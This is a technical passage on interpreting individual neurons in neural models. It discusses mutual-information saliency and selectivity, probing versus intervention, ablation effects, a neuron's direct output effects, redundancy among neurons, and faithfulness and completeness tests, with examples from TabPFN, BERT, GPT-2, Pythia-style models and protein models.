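Two studies tested the significance of selectivity. Both gave the records of emergency patients to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The categories were diagnostic codes, such as the code for heart failure. Both studies use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of each layer's output vectors, not neurons in an MLP's hidden layer.

Both studies measure association by mutual information, the average gain in the log-probability of the label from knowing the activation:

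$$I(a;y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y\mid a)}{P(y)}\right].$$

If the probe's straight-line model is right, the likelihood-ratio statistic divided by 2N estimates the mutual information between the activation and the label, where N is now the number of tokens. For the running example's digit neuron, the estimate is 1,610/20,000 ≈ 0.08. The uncertainty about the label is about 0.20 on the same scale, so knowing the activation removes about 41% of it. Unlike the slope, mutual information can detect a neuron that responds in both directions or only in the middle of its range.

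*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) defines a neuron's saliency for a category as its mutual information with that category, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The neuron's selectivity for the category is that saliency divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the categories tested. Suppose the digit neuron has a saliency of 0.41 for digits, 0.15 for prices and 0.04 for dates. Its selectivity for digits is 0.41/0.60, or 0.68. Adding 300 unrelated categories, each with an estimated saliency of 0.001, would lower that to 0.46. The measure also ignores untested categories, so a neuron that fires on both digits and musical instruments could score high for digits if nobody tested instruments.

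To get p-values, the researchers shuffled the patients' labels many times, moving all of a patient's codes together so that related diagnoses stayed related. They also corrected for the number of neuron-code pairs they tested. Less than 1% of the neurons were both significantly salient and significantly selective for some code, which is at most 46 of 4,608 (192 coordinates in each of 24 layers). One of the best pairs linked a neuron in the first layer with a group of disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance. The neuron's saliency was 0.12 lower for volume depletion, a closely related diagnosis.

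The researchers also selected neurons with two kinds of sparse probe, which found only some of the best pairs and missed the most selective ones. This is expected because an exhaustive search for the highest value of a measure always does at least as well on that measure as any other method. A probe trained to predict one diagnosis also isn't trained to avoid neurons that respond to others. Still, the result supports testing every neuron separately when selectivity is the aim.

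The earlier of the two studies, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, used a weaker test. For each code, it ranked the neurons by mutual information and divided each neuron's rank by the number of neurons to get its p-value for saliency. The top neuron always gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/2,304, however weak its association. The correction for multiple tests multiplies this by 2 × 2,304 × C, where C is the number of codes, so the corrected p-value can never be below 1. The study acknowledges that significance therefore depends in effect only on selectivity.

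Its best pair was significant in two of four prediction tasks. The highest selectivity was 0.73, so it found no neuron that responded almost exclusively to one code. The two significant pairs involved congenital malformations and transport accidents, and neither code appears among the later study's best pairs. The later study used a newer version of the model, a different saliency measure and only codes with at least 100 cases. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

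### Information that the model encodes but doesn't use

An activation encodes a category if a classifier can predict the category from it. The model uses that information only if changing the activation changes the output in a corresponding way. For example, you can predict a car's speed from the sound of its engine, but muffling the engine does not slow the car down.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argue that earlier studies of neurons confused the information a model encodes with the information it uses, and the quality of a probe with the quality of its neuron ranking. They studied the 768 coordinates of word representations in multilingual BERT, for 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical attribute (such as gender or tense).

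To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, they trained two classifiers, one linear and one that assumes activations are normally distributed, on the top neurons from several rankings, including random and reversed ones. In some cases, the second classifier did better with randomly chosen neurons than the linear one did with the neurons it had ranked highest. The second classifier also had lower control-task selectivity, so its accuracy probably came partly from memorising words. Where few activations were normally distributed, the linear classifier did better even with neurons from a poor ranking. In these cases, accuracy depended more on the classifier than on the neurons.

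Comparing single-neuron probes largely avoids this problem because every neuron gets the same simple classifier. But a neuron that carries the information can still score low because the probe is linear, as with the neuron that responds to digits in both directions.

To test use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations and looked at which word the model predicted. For a change from present to past tense, say, they moved each selected coordinate in the direction of its mean on past-tense words:

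$$a_j \leftarrow a_j + c_j\left(\mu_j^{\text{past}} - \mu_j^{\text{present}}\right).$$

The multiplier $c_j$ was 8 for the top-ranked coordinate and decreased to 0 for the last. A successful change keeps the word but alters the attribute, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept".

Moving 50 coordinates for Spanish gender in layer 2 made the model get 49% of words wrong, and 37% of all its predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting 50 coordinates from the same ranking to zero produced only 1% errors, none of which were the right word in the wrong gender. In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 to zero didn't change the error rate. The model only had to reproduce words visible in the input, and the remaining coordinates were probably enough for that.

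The simplest ranking, by the difference between class means, usually did worse than the other two in the probing tests but best in these interventions. For English tense in layer 2, moving 30 coordinates chosen by this ranking gave 38% intended changes, while moving 150 chosen by the ranking based on normal distributions gave 26%. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that probing accuracy is a poor guide to what a model uses.

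That conclusion seems right, but the comparison favours ranking by mean difference. Each move is proportional to the difference in means, so a ranking that selects large differences also gets larger moves. The moves are also far outside the normal range. Moving the running example's digit neuron from its non-digit average by eight times the gap between the means would raise its activation to 8.2, which is 14 standard deviations above its average on digits. Such an experiment shows that later layers can respond to the coordinates, but it's less clear that they do so at ordinary values.

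### Removing the French neuron

Ablation is a more conservative test of whether a neuron matters. Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron's activation to zero on every token and measured the increase in the model's loss, which is the average of −log p over tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss on French text rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion.

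Suppose the loss on French was 3 in the small model and 2 in the large one. The 8% increase would then be 0.24, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by $e^{-0.24}$, or about 0.79. The 0.2% increase would be 0.004, which barely changes the probability. So a neuron in a large model can detect French very well and still add almost nothing to predictions beyond what the rest of the model can supply.

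The 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 43 times as many neurons, and removing one neuron has an effect 40 times smaller. We would expect this if the larger model spread the same work over that many more neurons, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Setting the neuron's activation to zero hardly changed the loss on other kinds of text. This adds little to the evidence, because the activation on those texts is already close to zero. The increase in loss on French text is more informative.

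Setting a neuron's activation to zero can be misleading if the neuron is usually active outside the category. The English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, seemed unimportant until researchers replaced their activations with their averages on other languages. A researcher should therefore also try the neuron's mean activation on negatives, which would be 0.2 for the digit neuron.

### What a selective neuron does to the output

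The probe uses only a neuron's activation, not the output vector that the activation multiplies. Two digit neurons with the same activations therefore get the same slope, even if one has a large output vector and the other's is almost zero. The slope also doesn't reflect the output vector's direction, which can make the category more or less likely.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found neurons in late layers that lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as years. These neurons fire far more often when the actual next token is in that group. A probe that predicts "the next token is a year" would therefore have a positive slope on a neuron that makes the model less likely to predict a year. The researchers suggest that such neurons correct overconfident predictions when a year is plausible but not certain.

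To estimate a neuron's direct effect on each token, researchers multiply its output vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raised the scores of most tokens that begin with a capital letter and lowered those of most lower-case tokens. The lower-case exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", so the neurons may also help the model write web addresses, in which a full stop is followed by a name. Researchers looking only at the activations would probably have missed this second role.

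But a neuron with almost no direct effect can still matter. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had unusually large weights, although its direct effect on the scores varied less between tokens than that of any other neuron in the model. When the researchers fixed its activation at larger values, the normalising step before the output shrank all the scores. The ranking of the correct token hardly changed, but the model became less certain. For comparison, the researchers ran the same intervention on 20 random neurons from the last two layers.

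Other neurons act through attention. An attention head often puts nearly all its weight on the marker at the beginning of the text, which seems to switch the head off. The researchers found a neuron in layer 4 that increases this weight for one head in layer 5. When they deleted the neuron's contribution to the input of that head alone, the head's output grew. This kind of ablation shows more about a neuron's role than the change in overall loss does.

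### Redundancy

A small ablation effect does not prove that a neuron is unused, because other neurons may have the same effect. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to some direction of the residual stream on French tokens, and a neuron in a later layer fires if the total is at least 1. Removing either of the two leaves a total of 1, so the later neuron still fires, but removing both stops it. Single ablations would suggest that neither neuron matters, although the model needs at least one of them.

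Real models contain neurons that look like duplicates. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found many that respond to the same word, and 105 that respond to the beginning of the text. The study lists several possible reasons. Training penalises large weights, so spreading a computation over several neurons may reduce the penalty. Some duplicates could be left over from an earlier stage of training. Others may activate together only on common inputs and respond to different rare features.

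The study also suggests that duplicates work as an ensemble, in which each neuron makes its own errors and the average is more accurate than any single neuron. If ten neurons estimate the same quantity with independent errors of equal variance, removing one increases the variance of their average by only 11%, from 1/10 to 1/9 of a single neuron's variance. The researchers compared weights and found very few exact copies, which they take as support for the last two explanations, different rare features and ensembles.

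Gurnee and colleagues warn that redundancy can also make a sparse probe leave out an important neuron, because another neuron in the probe already supplies the same information. They suggest removing the neurons that a probe has found and searching again. Single-neuron probes avoid this problem because they score each neuron separately, so two duplicates would both appear near the top of the list.

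Researchers can use the list to test the redundancy explanation by ablating the best French neuron, then the best two, the best five and so on. They would compare each result with the effect of ablating equally many random neurons of similar activity from the same layers. If the loss on French rises sharply once the whole group is ablated, the single neuron probably had a role, and its duplicates compensated when it was ablated alone. If it doesn't, the case for redundancy is much weaker, although the backups may be neurons that respond less selectively to French, or may lie in attention heads.

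### Starting from the neurons that matter

Some researchers reverse the order and begin with the neurons that affect the output. Arora and colleagues, whose set of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement was mentioned at the start, estimated each neuron's effect from gradients. They then tested sets of neurons in two ways. Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb form, and let $m_0$ be its value when every neuron is fixed at its mean activation. Then

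$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{only the set}}-m_0}{m_{\text{full}}-m_0}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{without the set}}-m_0}{m_{\text{full}}-m_0}.$$

Faithfulness is measured with all neurons except the chosen ones held at their means, and completeness with only the chosen ones held at their means. An ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. The chosen set came close to both values on held-out sentences.

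The completeness test checks for redundancy. If neurons outside the set could do the same job, the model would still choose the right verb with the set disabled, and the score would be well above 0. In a second task, the researchers found small groups of neurons that represent a step of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

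However, this doesn't show that the neurons are selective, since they may also fire on unrelated inputs that the agreement sentences don't include. To find out, a researcher has to test the neurons against labelled categories on ordinary text.

Pomerants and colleagues estimated neurons' effects and tested their selectivity in the protein models ESM-3 and ESM-C. The models had to fill in a hidden amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in the same protein, sometimes with small differences. The researchers first estimated every neuron's effect on the answer. In ESM-3, keeping about 3% of the neurons in each relevant layer preserved most of the performance of the components they had identified for the task. They then computed AUCs for a list of categories for each of the neurons most consistently identified as important, 3,394 in ESM-3 and 3,510 in ESM-C.

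Almost all of these neurons scored far above random on their best category, and AUCs were higher in early layers than in later ones. The most common match was a single amino acid, followed by groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. Since each token is one amino acid, a neuron selective for a single amino acid is much like a language model's neuron selective for a single word.

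Choosing the highest AUC across many categories inflates it, just as choosing the highest across many neurons does. But if 40 categories were unrelated to a neuron and each AUC had a standard error of 0.02, the highest would typically be about 0.54, far below the 0.75 threshold for the later analysis of what the neurons do.

In that analysis, neurons for groups of similar amino acids contributed most in early layers, and neurons for single amino acids contributed more in later ones. Neurons that detect repeated segments often made the correct amino acid less likely, even though the task was to complete a repeat.
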